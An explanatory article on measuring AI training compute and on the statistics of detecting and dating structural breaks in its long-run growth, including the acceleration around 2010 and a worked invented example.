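# Structural breaks in the long-run growth of AI training compute: detection, dating and meaning

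## What the training compute record measures and what counts as a break

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of a machine-learning model, the run that sets its parameters (the numbers inside the model). Researchers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Their estimates go back to the early 1950s and span about 21 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the trend at about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the largest public database of such figures, estimates that the language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

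Training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law for half a century, then several times faster from about 2010. Researchers have argued for further changes in late 2015, around 2018 and after 2020, but they disagree about the dates, the causes and, in some cases, whether anything changed. Each of these claims concerns a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process that generates a data series. Here, that means a change in the growth rate of training compute, its level or both.

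Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often simplify it to a doubling of computing performance over the same period.

### Why researchers count per model

The modern record starts with *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They attribute progress in AI to algorithms, data and compute, and consider compute by far the easiest to quantify. They measured the compute used to train individual models because they expected it to track how powerful the best models are better than chip speed or the capacity of the largest data centre would.

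The distinction matters because a large data centre does not automatically produce a large model. Engineers have to split one training run across many chips, and for years they could do so only to a limited degree. According to OpenAI, most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most training now runs) because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. A company with a thousand GPUs in 2013 would have had no practical way to use them all to train one network.

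The EU's AI Act has since adopted the per-model count too, using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capabilities, citing its link with benchmark performance.

Developers usually train a system several times while they tune its design, but the record omits these trial runs because, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains, researchers seldom report them. The figures therefore understate the total compute used to develop a model, and they can't show whether the share that goes into trial runs has changed over time.

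### Two ways to estimate a training run

Few papers state their training compute outright, so somebody has to work it out. One method counts operations. During training, each example passes forward through the network to produce an output and then backward to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which gives the formula

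training compute ≈ operations per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through the whole data set. OpenAI's appendix applies it to AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. The inputs are 1.2 million images, 90 epochs, 0.75 billion multiply-add steps per image, two FLOP per multiply-add, and the factor of three. The appendix gives the answer as 470 petaFLOP, a petaFLOP being 10¹⁵ FLOP. (The printed inputs multiply to about 486, presumably because of rounding.)

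The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. Two chips with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, running for 5.5 days at an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent, perform about 500 petaFLOP.

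OpenAI worked out both figures for several other systems as a check:

| System | Counting operations (petaFLOP) | Chip time (petaFLOP) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 470 | 500 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7,300 | 8,100 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 8,524 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 26,000 | 21,000 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1,900,000 | 2,800,000 | 1.5 |

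A similar comparison in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* found gaps of no more than a factor of 1.7. This is only partly reassuring, because both methods can be applied only to unusually well-documented papers. For other papers, the chip-time method relies on guesses. OpenAI assumed 33 per cent utilisation for GPUs, while Epoch AI often assumed 10 per cent when building the 2022 data set, and that difference alone changes an estimate by a factor of three. Researchers therefore usually prefer to count operations when the architecture and the amount of data are known.

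OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two to three of the true value for models after 2012. It aimed only for the right order of magnitude for the older systems it added in 2019, whose papers often omit the computing set-up. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within about a factor of two, and multiplied each one by a random number between ½ and 2 when they computed their error margins.

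The training compute of the newest models is hard to estimate again, this time because their developers disclose little. *Estimation*, part of Epoch AI's database documentation, describes a third method for such cases. Analysts fit curves that relate benchmark scores to training compute for models where both are known, then use them to infer the compute of an undisclosed model from its scores. Epoch AI estimated Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in this way, and derived a figure for Mistral Large from the reported cost of training and a cloud provider's prices. Each entry in the database has a grade that corresponds to a 90 per cent interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". GPT-4 is graded "speculative", so the interval around its central estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP runs from roughly 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶.

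Developers can estimate their own training compute far more accurately than outsiders can, and regulators expect them to. The European Commission (2025) names a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and the trade publication PPC Land reports that estimates from either must be accurate to within 30 per cent.

Random errors of a factor of two or three add noise to a record that covers 21 orders of magnitude, but they rarely create a pattern in it. Errors tied to a date are more worrying. Chips run much faster when they store each number in 16 bits instead of 32, and papers often omit the format. For hardware in papers from 2018, Epoch AI gives average peak speeds of 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 32 bits and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, a twelvefold gap. It advises assuming 32 bits for work before 2019 and leaning towards 16 bits for big corporate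 models. These defaults are sensible, but a wrong guess could shift some chip-time estimates by close to an order of magnitude, and the default changes around the time some researchers see a break.

### Growth on a log scale

On an ordinary chart of training compute, everything before the last couple of years would lie flat along the bottom. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm, so that each step up the axis is a multiplication by ten. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line:

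log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t,

where C is training compute, t is time in years, a sets the level and b is the slope in orders of magnitude a year.

Researchers report the same slope in different units. If compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, and the slope in orders of magnitude a year is the base-10 logarithm of that factor. A doubling time of six months, for example, gives a growth factor of 4 and a slope of about 0.6. Dividing 3.6 by the slope gives the doubling time in months.

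Sevilla and colleagues round slopes to one decimal place, so a slope of "0.2" could be anything between 0.15 and 0.25, which gives a doubling time of anywhere from 24 to 14 months. The doubling times in their tables are a better guide. Older sources also use the petaFLOP/s-day, the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, which equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Kinks, jumps and what resembles them

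A kink is a break in which the growth rate changes but the level does not. On a log chart two straight lines of different slope meet at a point. In symbols, the trend gains a term that is zero until the break date t* and grows steadily afterwards:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − t*),

with d the change in slope. In a jump the level itself shifts at t*, so the line stops and restarts higher or lower. The slope after a jump may be the old one or a new one.

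Kinks are much harder to date than jumps. A jump of two orders of magnitude is clear from the first few models after it. But if the slope rises from 0.2 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compute after one year is only 2.5 times the old trend, which is within the error of many single estimates. It takes two and a half years to reach ten times the old trend.

Those first few models could also be outliers, meaning that they lie far from the trend and later models do not continue at their level. The standard example is a pair of Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and Epoch AI left them out of its preferred analysis of the largest models because these two alone change the overall trend. An outlier and the start of a jump look the same at release. Only later models can show which it was, and even then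 people may disagree about which models belong to the new level.

Growth can also accelerate smoothly, so that the line on the log chart curves upwards with no particular date at which anything changed. Fitting two straight lines to such a curve will still produce a best-fitting break date. Epoch AI therefore compared a plain exponential, an exponential with a kink, an exponential with a discontinuity, and a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises with the level. It leaves open the possibility that even the change around 2010 was part of a gradual acceleration. How well statistical tests can distinguish these shapes depends heavily on which AI models are in the dataset.

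### How models enter the record

The compute record has one point for each selected model, placed at its publication date, whereas economists who look for breaks usually have a figure for every month or quarter. The points are concentrated in recent years. After Sevilla and colleagues removed a few models with unusually low compute, 19 models remained for 1952 to 2009, about one every three years, and 98 for 2010 to 2022.

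The choice of models matters a great deal because systems from the same year can use very different amounts of compute. OpenAI estimated that, in 2014, the translation system Seq2Seq used over a hundred times as much compute as the paper that introduced Adam, now a standard training technique.

To enter the 2022 data set, a model had to include a learning component, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, which meant having more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance or use in a notable setting. Recent papers have had little time to gather citations, so Sevilla and colleagues used judgement to choose models from 2020 onwards. They acknowledged that the data set is tilted towards academic publications, work in English, and large, recent models.

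The inclusion rules have changed since then. Epoch AI's current documentation, *Inclusion*, sets the citation threshold at 5,000, although Epoch's data page still gives 1,000. Models also qualify if they have over a million monthly users, or if they cost more than $1 million to train or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. The cost rule calls for some caution in a study of compute growth because it selects models for their high compute.

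The data sets have grown quickly. Sevilla and colleagues report that the 2018 analysis used 15 systems, that a 2019 addendum added 10 older ones, and that Alex Lyzhov added seven newer ones in 2021. Their own 2022 paper had 123 systems, including 98 from 2010 onwards. By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 estimates for notable models published between 2010 and May 2024, which is comparable with the 98 rather than the 123. By Epoch AI's count, its whole database held 3,545 models as of 13 June 2026, but only 215 were from before 2010.

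Collecting more data has not removed the gaps in the record, and the gaps are not random. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that level but lacked confirmed training details. Sevilla and colleagues point out that adding small, little-cited models evenly across all periods would only lower the trend line. However, recent ones are easier to find, and adding mostly those would change the slope.

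Researchers can draw several series from one database. Notable models are all those that meet the entry criteria (the 2022 paper calls its selection milestone models). Frontier models were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as models grow. Record-setters each used more training compute than every earlier model. Sevilla and colleagues had only 26 record-setters across seventy years and warned against fitting trends to them because outliers are likely to dominate. Their paper also separates out "large-scale" models, which used far more compute than others released at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the same name for any model above a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

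The definition of the frontier has also changed. In April 2025 a data page from Epoch AI defined it as the top five models instead of the top ten. This choice has little effect on the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from five to twenty and got estimates between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year for 2010 to May 2024. Counting all notable models instead of only frontier models has a larger effect, lowering the estimate to 4.1 times a year.

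A break in one series need not show up in another. If a few companies begin to spend a hundred times more on individual models while everyone else carries on as before, the series of record-setting models jumps at once. The frontier series rises later, as the new models push older ones out of the top ten, and the average of all notable models may hardly change.

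## How a break is detected and dated

Two lines that meet at a point always fit a series at least as well as one straight line, because a straight line is the case where both slopes are equal. A better fit alone is therefore not evidence of a break. Researchers have to work out how much the fit would improve by chance, and then how precisely they can date the change from the data.

They usually compare a single line, a kink and a jump. One equation covers all three:

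log₁₀ C = a + b·t + [c + d·(t − t*)]·1(t > t*)

The term 1(t > t*) is 0 up to the break date t* and 1 afterwards, c is the size of the jump, and d is the change in slope. If c and d are both zero, the equation gives the single line. If only c is zero, it gives the kink, and if only d is zero, the line jumps to a new level but keeps its slope. Fitting a separate line to each side of a date is equivalent to estimating both c and d.

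### A date chosen in advance

An invented series of twelve points, one every two years from 2000 to 2022, shows the arithmetic. The underlying trend starts at zero on the log scale and rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2010 and by 0.6 a year after that, so the doubling time falls from 18 months to six. The points alternate between 0.5 above this trend and 0.5 below it, starting above it in 2000. An error of 0.5 orders of magnitude is a factor of about three, which is modest for compute data. Real errors would not alternate so neatly, and random errors would shift the best-fitting date from one sample to the next.

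Least squares fits a line using the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals (SSR). A residual is the vertical distance from a point to the fitted line. The SSR is 8.957 for a single straight line fitted to all twelve points and 2.933 for a line with a kink in 2010.

The Chow test, which dates from 1960, turns this improvement into one number:

F = [(SSR of single line − SSR with break) ÷ k] ÷ [SSR with break ÷ (n − m)]

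Here n is the number of points, k is the number of coefficients the break adds, and m is the total number of coefficients in the equation with the break. The top of the fraction is the improvement per added coefficient, and the bottom is an estimate of the noise. The kink adds one coefficient, for a total of three, so F = 6.024 ÷ (2.933 ÷ 9), or about 18.5.

If there were no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 5.12, the critical value, only 5 per cent of the time. The critical value depends on the number of points and falls to 3.84 in a very long series. F for the invented series is well above the critical value, but the comparison is valid only if someone chose 2010 as the break date before seeing the data.

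### Searching for the date

The date of a break is usually unknown, so the natural approach is to test every possible date. The table gives F for a kink in each year from 2004 to 2016. The last column gives F with errors of ±1.0, a factor of ten.

| Year of kink | F with errors of 0.5 | F with errors of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 2006 | 11.3 | 4.2 |
| 2008 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 2010 | 18.5 | 4.9 |
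| 2012 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| 2014 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 2016 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The highest F falls in the right year, but with the smaller errors, six of the seven dates pass the threshold of 5.12. A researcher who had chosen 2006 or 2014 beforehand, perhaps because a famous model was released that year, would also have found a "significant" break. A significant Chow test at a chosen date is evidence that the trend changed somewhere, but only weak evidence that it changed at that date.

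The search also makes false alarms more likely. Seven independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about 30 per cent of the time. The real figure is lower because tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same information, but it is still well above 5 per cent. The largest F over all candidate dates, known as sup-F, therefore needs a higher critical value.

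Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace the idea of testing at the best-fitting date to Richard Quandt in 1960. Finding the right critical values took another three decades because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. Econometricians often call this the Davies problem. It gives sup-F a non-standard distribution, which Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out for a wide class of models.

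Ten years later, Andrews (2003) recomputed the critical values in a corrigendum of the same title, using 100,000 simulations for each. The values depend on trimming, the share of observations at each end that the search leaves out. Researchers trim because a line through two or three points can take almost any slope. For one changing coefficient at the 5 per cent level, the critical value is 3.79 when the midpoint is the only candidate date, close to the textbook 3.84. It rises to 7.47 with 30 per cent trimming, 8.68 with the usual 15 per cent and 9.71 with 5 per cent. For two changing coefficients, the critical value with 15 per cent trimming is 11.72. This applies to a Wald statistic, which is roughly F multiplied by the number of changing coefficients, so the equivalent threshold for F is 5.86.

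The kink in the invented series has an F of 18.5, well above the threshold of 8.68. With the larger errors, F is only 4.9, below even the lower threshold for a date known in advance, although the trend's slope still triples.

### Why the printed tables mislead for compute data

The printed critical values apply to stationary explanatory variables, whose statistical behaviour stays the same throughout the sample. In a compute trend, the explanatory variable is calendar time, which only increases. Theory for trending variables exists, but the familiar value of 8.68 does not carry over to a kink in a trend, so a test statistic just above or below it is not decisive.

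Small samples are a further problem. In his lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) searched quarterly US output data from 1960 to 2011 for a break in seven coefficients and obtained a statistic of 27, just above the 1 per cent critical value of 26.72. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if nothing had changed, was 0.008. He then simulated the test on artificial data with no break, keeping the explanatory variables fixed and drawing noise in proportion to each observation's actual residual. Running the entire search on each artificial series gave a p-value of 0.106, so the result was no longer significant, even with about two hundred observations.

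This is a form of bootstrap, which resamples or simulates data to estimate how much a result varies by chance. It suits compute data better than a printed table because the simulated series can have the same dates and number of points as the real one. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or when the size of the errors changes over time. They recommend a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each residual at its own date and randomises its sign or size. Compute data has at least the second problem, because estimates for early systems are much rougher than those for later ones.

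### Choosing between a line, a kink and a jump

An F test compares one pair of equations at a time. To rank several, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For least-squares fits it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n·ln(SSR ÷ n) + p·ln n,

where p is the number of estimated parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with every parameter, so lower is better. With twelve points each parameter costs 2.48.

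For the series with errors of 0.5, the BIC is 1.5 for a single line, −7.0 for a kink in 2010 (counting the date as a parameter), and −5.3 for two separate lines, one for the points up to 2010 and one for those from 2012 on. The separate lines fit slightly better than the kink, but not by enough to justify the extra parameter. BIC therefore clearly favors a break, and mildly favors a kink over a jump. With errors of 1.0, the BIC is 9.9 for the single line and 9.7 for the kink, a difference too small to choose between them.

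Whether to count the break date as a parameter in BIC is a matter of convention, because the usual justification for BIC doesn't cover a parameter that disappears when there is no break. In the noisier series, leaving the date out would increase the kinked model's BIC lead from 0.2 to 2.7, enough for some analysts to report a break. A paper that reports a small BIC difference should say whether it counts the date.

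Cross-validation does not use the penalty. In ten-fold cross-validation, analysts split the data into ten parts, fit each equation to nine of them and measure its error on the tenth, repeating this until every part has been left out once. An equation that has fitted noise should predict the omitted points badly. But if the parts are random, most omitted AI models are close in date to some of those used for fitting. The method then measures how well an equation fills gaps, which is easier than predicting the next few years. Epoch AI used ten-fold cross-validation alongside BIC and bootstrap resampling in its 2024 comparison, and required at least ten models on each side of a break.

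### How precisely the data fix the date

The standard estimate of the break date is the date with the lowest SSR. A researcher can test each observed date in turn or let t* fall between observations, as segmented regression does. Its best-known algorithm, by the statistician Vito Muggeo, starts from a guessed date and repeatedly moves it, using the size of the gap between the two fitted lines at that date, until the lines meet. In the invented series, the best kink stays at exactly 2010 even when it can fall between observations.

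That looks more precise than it is. One way to form an interval is to keep every date whose fit is not much worse than the best, using the rule n·ln(SSR at that date ÷ lowest SSR) < 3.84 for roughly 95 per cent confidence. With errors of 0.5, the rule keeps 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012. With errors of 1.0, it keeps every candidate from 2004 to 2016. The intervals are wide because kinks at neighbouring dates produce almost the same curve. The kink terms for 2010 and 2012 have a correlation of 0.96 even after the straight-line part they share is removed. The date of a break can therefore be uncertain by six years even when there is little doubt that growth sped up.

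Casini and Perron explain that, in the standard theory, lengthening a series makes the estimated position of a break more and more exact as a fraction of the whole series, but does not shrink the error in the date itself to zero. The evidence about the date comes from the observations around the break, and later years don't add to those.

Different methods also give different intervals. Hansen compares a traditional formula by Jushan Bai with a more cautious one by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller. For the doubtful break in US output, Bai's 90 per cent interval runs from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982, while the cautious interval runs from 1981 to 2011. For a much clearer break, a fall in the variance of output around 1983, Bai's interval extends at most two quarters either side of the estimated date, while the cautious interval spans thirteen years. Elliott and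 Müller argue that intervals like Bai's are too narrow when breaks are small or moderate, but Hansen is unsure whether theirs are too wide.

To compute a bootstrap interval for a break date, the analyst draws many resamples of the data, repeats the complete search in each and reports the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of the resulting dates. If the resamples split between two distant dates, that split is also worth reporting, because an interval that covers both dates includes years in between that no resample produced.

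Bayesian change-point models give each date a probability instead. Siddhartha Chib showed in 1998 that a series with several breaks is equivalent to a process moving through hidden states, as Park and Sohn (2018) explain in *Detecting Structural Changes in Longitudinal Network Data*. At each step the process either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and it never goes back. The model estimates the chance of a move at each point. A simpler calculation is enough for the invented series. It assumes exactly one kink, gives the seven dates in the table equal odds beforehand and uses standard flat priors for everything else. With errors of 0.5, the probability of 2010 is about 44 per cent, against 18 for 2008, 15 for 2006 and 11 for 2012. These figures depend on the assumption that there was a kink, and stronger prior beliefs about the date would change them.

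### More than one break

Researchers have claimed three or four breaks in training compute since 2010, and the search grows quickly with the number of breaks. Placing three breaks among the 117 models that Sevilla and colleagues kept can be done in about 250,000 ways. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes the standard shortcut, developed by Bai and Perron. Any set of breaks cuts the series into segments, and 117 points contain only 6,903 possible segments. The computer fits a line to each segment once, then finds the combination with the lowest total SSR. (Kinks need a modified search because neighbouring lines have to meet.)

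Deciding how many breaks to allow is harder. Bai and Perron proposed testing for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on until a test detects no further break. Casini and Perron warn against doing this mechanically because it can stop too early. A typical example is a series that goes from slow growth to fast and back to slow. A single break describes it poorly, so the first test may detect nothing. They therefore suggest starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five. In simulations they cite, this kind of sequential testing was better than information criteria for choosing the number of breaks.

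Claims about successive eras of compute growth are safer if they come from a joint search over all the break dates than from a sequential search, which finds the largest break first, splits the series there and looks for another in each half. In large samples, the sequential search works for shifts in an average level, because its first step settles on one of the true breaks. But Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result by Yang that it fails for breaks in a linear trend, which is the form compute data takes. The first date found may then not correspond to any real break.

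### A live case with seventeen models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a well-documented search for a break in a very short series. The benchmark measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning research problems. Its main metric is the compute multiplier, the computation the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needs. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computation as the expert. The multiplier measures capability, not training compute, but the statistical problem is the same.

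They fitted trends to 17 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 5.5 in 2026. A single line on a log scale explained 82 per cent of the variation. They then ran a Chow scan, fitting two separate lines and computing the F statistic for every release date with at least three models on each side. F peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Two lines split at that date explained 96 per cent of the variation. Before it, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95 per cent interval 6.6 to 54), and afterwards every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0).

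Jaffe and Sherburn made two corrections for having searched for the break date. To judge significance, they generated 3,000 artificial series by shuffling residuals around the single line and scanned each one for its best date. Fewer than one in a thousand produced a peak as high as 26.5. To obtain the interval for the doubling time, they resampled tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the break date afresh each time. The chosen date was the release of GPT-5.2 in 48 per cent of resamples and the later release of GPT-5.4 in another 20 per cent. Fixing the date at 11 December would have narrowed the interval to between 2.3 and 4.8 months. About a quarter of the width of the published interval therefore comes from uncertainty about the date, which studies leave out when they pick a date and then treat it as known.

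Using the bootstrap changes the conclusion for a second measure in the same paper, the performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of the computation used. Its scan peaked on the same day with an F of 7.2, above the 5.86 threshold for a break implied by Andrews's table for two coefficients. But the bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn rightly kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

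The scan compares one line with two, so it would also reject a single line if growth had sped up smoothly. Jaffe and Sherburn describe residuals that are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which is the pattern smooth acceleration would leave. When they forced the two lines to meet, the later doubling time was 2.5 months, so the acceleration doesn't depend on allowing a jump. Shuffling the residuals also treats them as independent and equally variable, which may not be true for successive models from the same few companies. The scan also can't show which of the two measures matters, and only one of them accelerated.

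The later trend also covers less than a year. Without the two newest models, the break was significant in 82 per cent of resamples, compared with at least 91 per cent in every other check. This is quite strong evidence that the compute multiplier began to grow faster around the end of 2025, though the exact figure of 3.0 months is less certain.

### Few early points

Only 19 of the 117 models in the data of Sevilla and colleagues date from before 2010. Standard trimming excludes the first and last 15 per cent of models, about 18 at each end, as possible break points. A search can therefore hardly consider any date before 2009, and could not find a break in the 1980s, however large. Although the change around 2010 comes late in the record by calendar year, it is at the edge of the permitted range because trimming counts models rather than years.

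The early models also strongly influence the fitted line. A model from the 1950s is so far from the rest in time that a tenfold error in its estimated compute can noticeably change the fitted slope before 2010. Refitting the line without each of the earliest models in turn is a crude but useful check.

### Shared errors

Most resampling methods assume that the errors in different models' compute estimates are independent, in which case they largely average out over a hundred models. An error shared by every model after a certain date would remain. If analysts assumed the wrong number format for all of these models and so underestimated each one's compute tenfold, the record would show a false drop equal to 20 months of growth at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Resampling the models would reproduce this drop.

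Resampling whole groups partly fixes this. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks as well as runs because every model faced the same eight tasks, and the choice of tasks was the main source of uncertainty. The equivalent for training compute would be to vary the assumed utilisation or number format for all affected models together and search for the break again. If the break moves or disappears, the assumption produced it.

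### Selecting the largest models

The frontier and record-setting series contain only models that exceeded earlier ones, so their points are not independent. An exceptionally large model raises the threshold for later models, which excludes smaller ones and keeps the series above the trend for a while. A test that assumes independent errors may wrongly identify this run of high points as a change in the trend.

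Selecting only the largest models can create apparent growth when typical models haven't changed. Suppose the compute of new models varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest of ten models published in a year will on average lie 1.5 orders of magnitude above that average, and the largest of a hundred will lie 2.5 above. Increasing the number of models from ten to a hundred, through more publishing or more data collection, would therefore raise the annual maximum tenfold.

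Bootstrapping the selected models doesn't reproduce this effect because the selection has already happened. The resampling should start from the full database and choose the top ten again in every resample. Even then, it can't include models that never entered the database.

### Breaks near the end

People usually care most about the most recent break, which is also the hardest to establish. Suppose the invented series, with errors of 0.5, stopped in 2014. By then the underlying trend would be 40 times above its old path, yet F for a kink in 2010 would be only 2.7, below the critical value of 6.6 for such a short series. Two more years of data would add one point and raise F to 9.6, above the new critical value of 6.0. Both critical values assume that the break date is known in advance.

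Hansen notes that sup-F tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a sample, and trimming rules out the last dates. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* observes that most research since 1960 has assumed a break somewhere in the middle, and develops tests that allow it anywhere. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, offers evidence that Chow-type tests can also detect changes at the ends. These results describe how the tests behave as data accumulates, so they can't make two or three new models informative about a slope. Outsiders also know least about the compute of the newest models.

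### Breaks and random walks

All the tests so far assume that a series fluctuates around a trend and keeps returning to it. The series may instead be a random walk with drift, in which each year's growth is an average rate plus a shock, and each shock permanently changes the level of the series. Such a series can grow quickly for one decade and slowly for the next without any change in the underlying process.

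If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, average growth in two successive decades will differ by more than 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the size of the break in the invented series, about 7 per cent of the time. A researcher free to choose the dates would find such differences more often.

Pierre Perron warned in 1989 of the reverse error, in which standard tests can misclassify a series with a stable trend and one real break as a random walk. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists methods for telling the two apart among the field's three major advances of the previous fifteen years. Later tests are designed to be valid in either case. Casini and Perron describe one by David Harvey and colleagues that combines two estimates of the change in slope, one from the levels of the series and the other from its year-to-year changes, and weights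 them by how persistent the errors appear. Another, by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu, estimates the persistence directly and treats the series as a random walk if the estimate is close enough to one.

These tests need evenly spaced observations, which the compute record lacks. Researchers could take annual averages, but only about a dozen years have enough models. Whether temporary scatter around a trend or lasting shocks are more plausible depends on the series. Notable models from the same year vary widely in compute, and one model's budget has little effect on another's, so scatter around a trend seems reasonable. At the frontier, a company that has built a larger cluster will use it again for its next model, and its competitors will try to match it. Shocks at the frontier therefore probably last, so a change in slope there needs stronger evidence than the usual tests suggest.

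## The speed-up between 2010 and 2012

The claim that growth in training compute sped up sharply in the early 2010s goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which covers 15 systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate their compute. A single trend line fitted to them on a log scale gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero took over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

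The 2018 chart could not show a break because it contained almost no systems older than AlexNet. In November 2019, OpenAI published an addendum on older systems, beginning with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. OpenAI found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The addendum's chart labels eleven older systems (Sevilla and colleagues count ten), or about one every five years.

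OpenAI described the older trend as roughly tracking Moore's law, but it later changed the doubling time it used for Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording of the 2018 post, which compared a 3.5-month doubling time with an 18-month one that would have produced only a twelvefold increase. The current text gives 3.4 months, two years and sevenfold. The point about modern systems is the same in both versions, but agreement with "Moore's law" is a loose test if the doubling time can be anything from 18 to 24 months.

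### Growth before and after the break

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with far more systems. They found a doubling time of 21.3 months for the 19 models from 1952 to 2009, with a 95 per cent interval of 16.2 to 31.3, and 5.6 months for the 98 models from 2010 to February 2022. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* restates the later rate as 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.3, or doubling times of 6.2 to 5.0 months.

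The 2022 paper gives the earlier doubling time as 20 months in the abstract, but as 21.3 and 18 months elsewhere. All three figures, and OpenAI's figure of two years, lie within the published interval. These doubling times correspond to slopes of 0.15 to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, less than a third of the later slope of about 0.645. The choice of figure therefore has little effect on the conclusion that growth sped up, but it does affect the estimated date of the speed-up.

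Errors in the compute estimates can't explain the change. If the old trend had continued, it would have reached about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by February 2022. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to models released since AlexNet reaches 7 × 10²², about three million times higher. Even a tenfold error in every early estimate would leave most of that gap.

The speed-up also appears when the data are divided in other ways. Among record-setting models, the doubling time fell from 19.9 months before 2009 to 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016, although the later figure comes from only seven models. Nor did the change come from a shift towards one kind of AI. Between 2009 and 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months among vision models and every 4.8 months among language models. Games showed no consistent trend. On a newer data page, Epoch AI fits 428 notable models from 2010 onwards and obtains growth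 of 4.7 times a year, a doubling every 5.4 months. (The same page's headline gives 4.4 times.)

### Why 3.4 months became 5.6

Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year, while compute that doubles every 5.6 months grows 4.4-fold. After five years, forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's 3.4-month figure had exaggerated the pace by about a factor of two.

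Their data set had more systems than OpenAI's and ran until 2022. Unlike OpenAI, they also treated the largest models as a separate group. To find out which difference mattered, they refitted the trend to OpenAI's period. The table shows the results with and without the models they classed as large-scale.

| Period | Models included | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
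| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | Without large-scale | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Without large-scale | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | Without large-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 5.0 to 6.8 |

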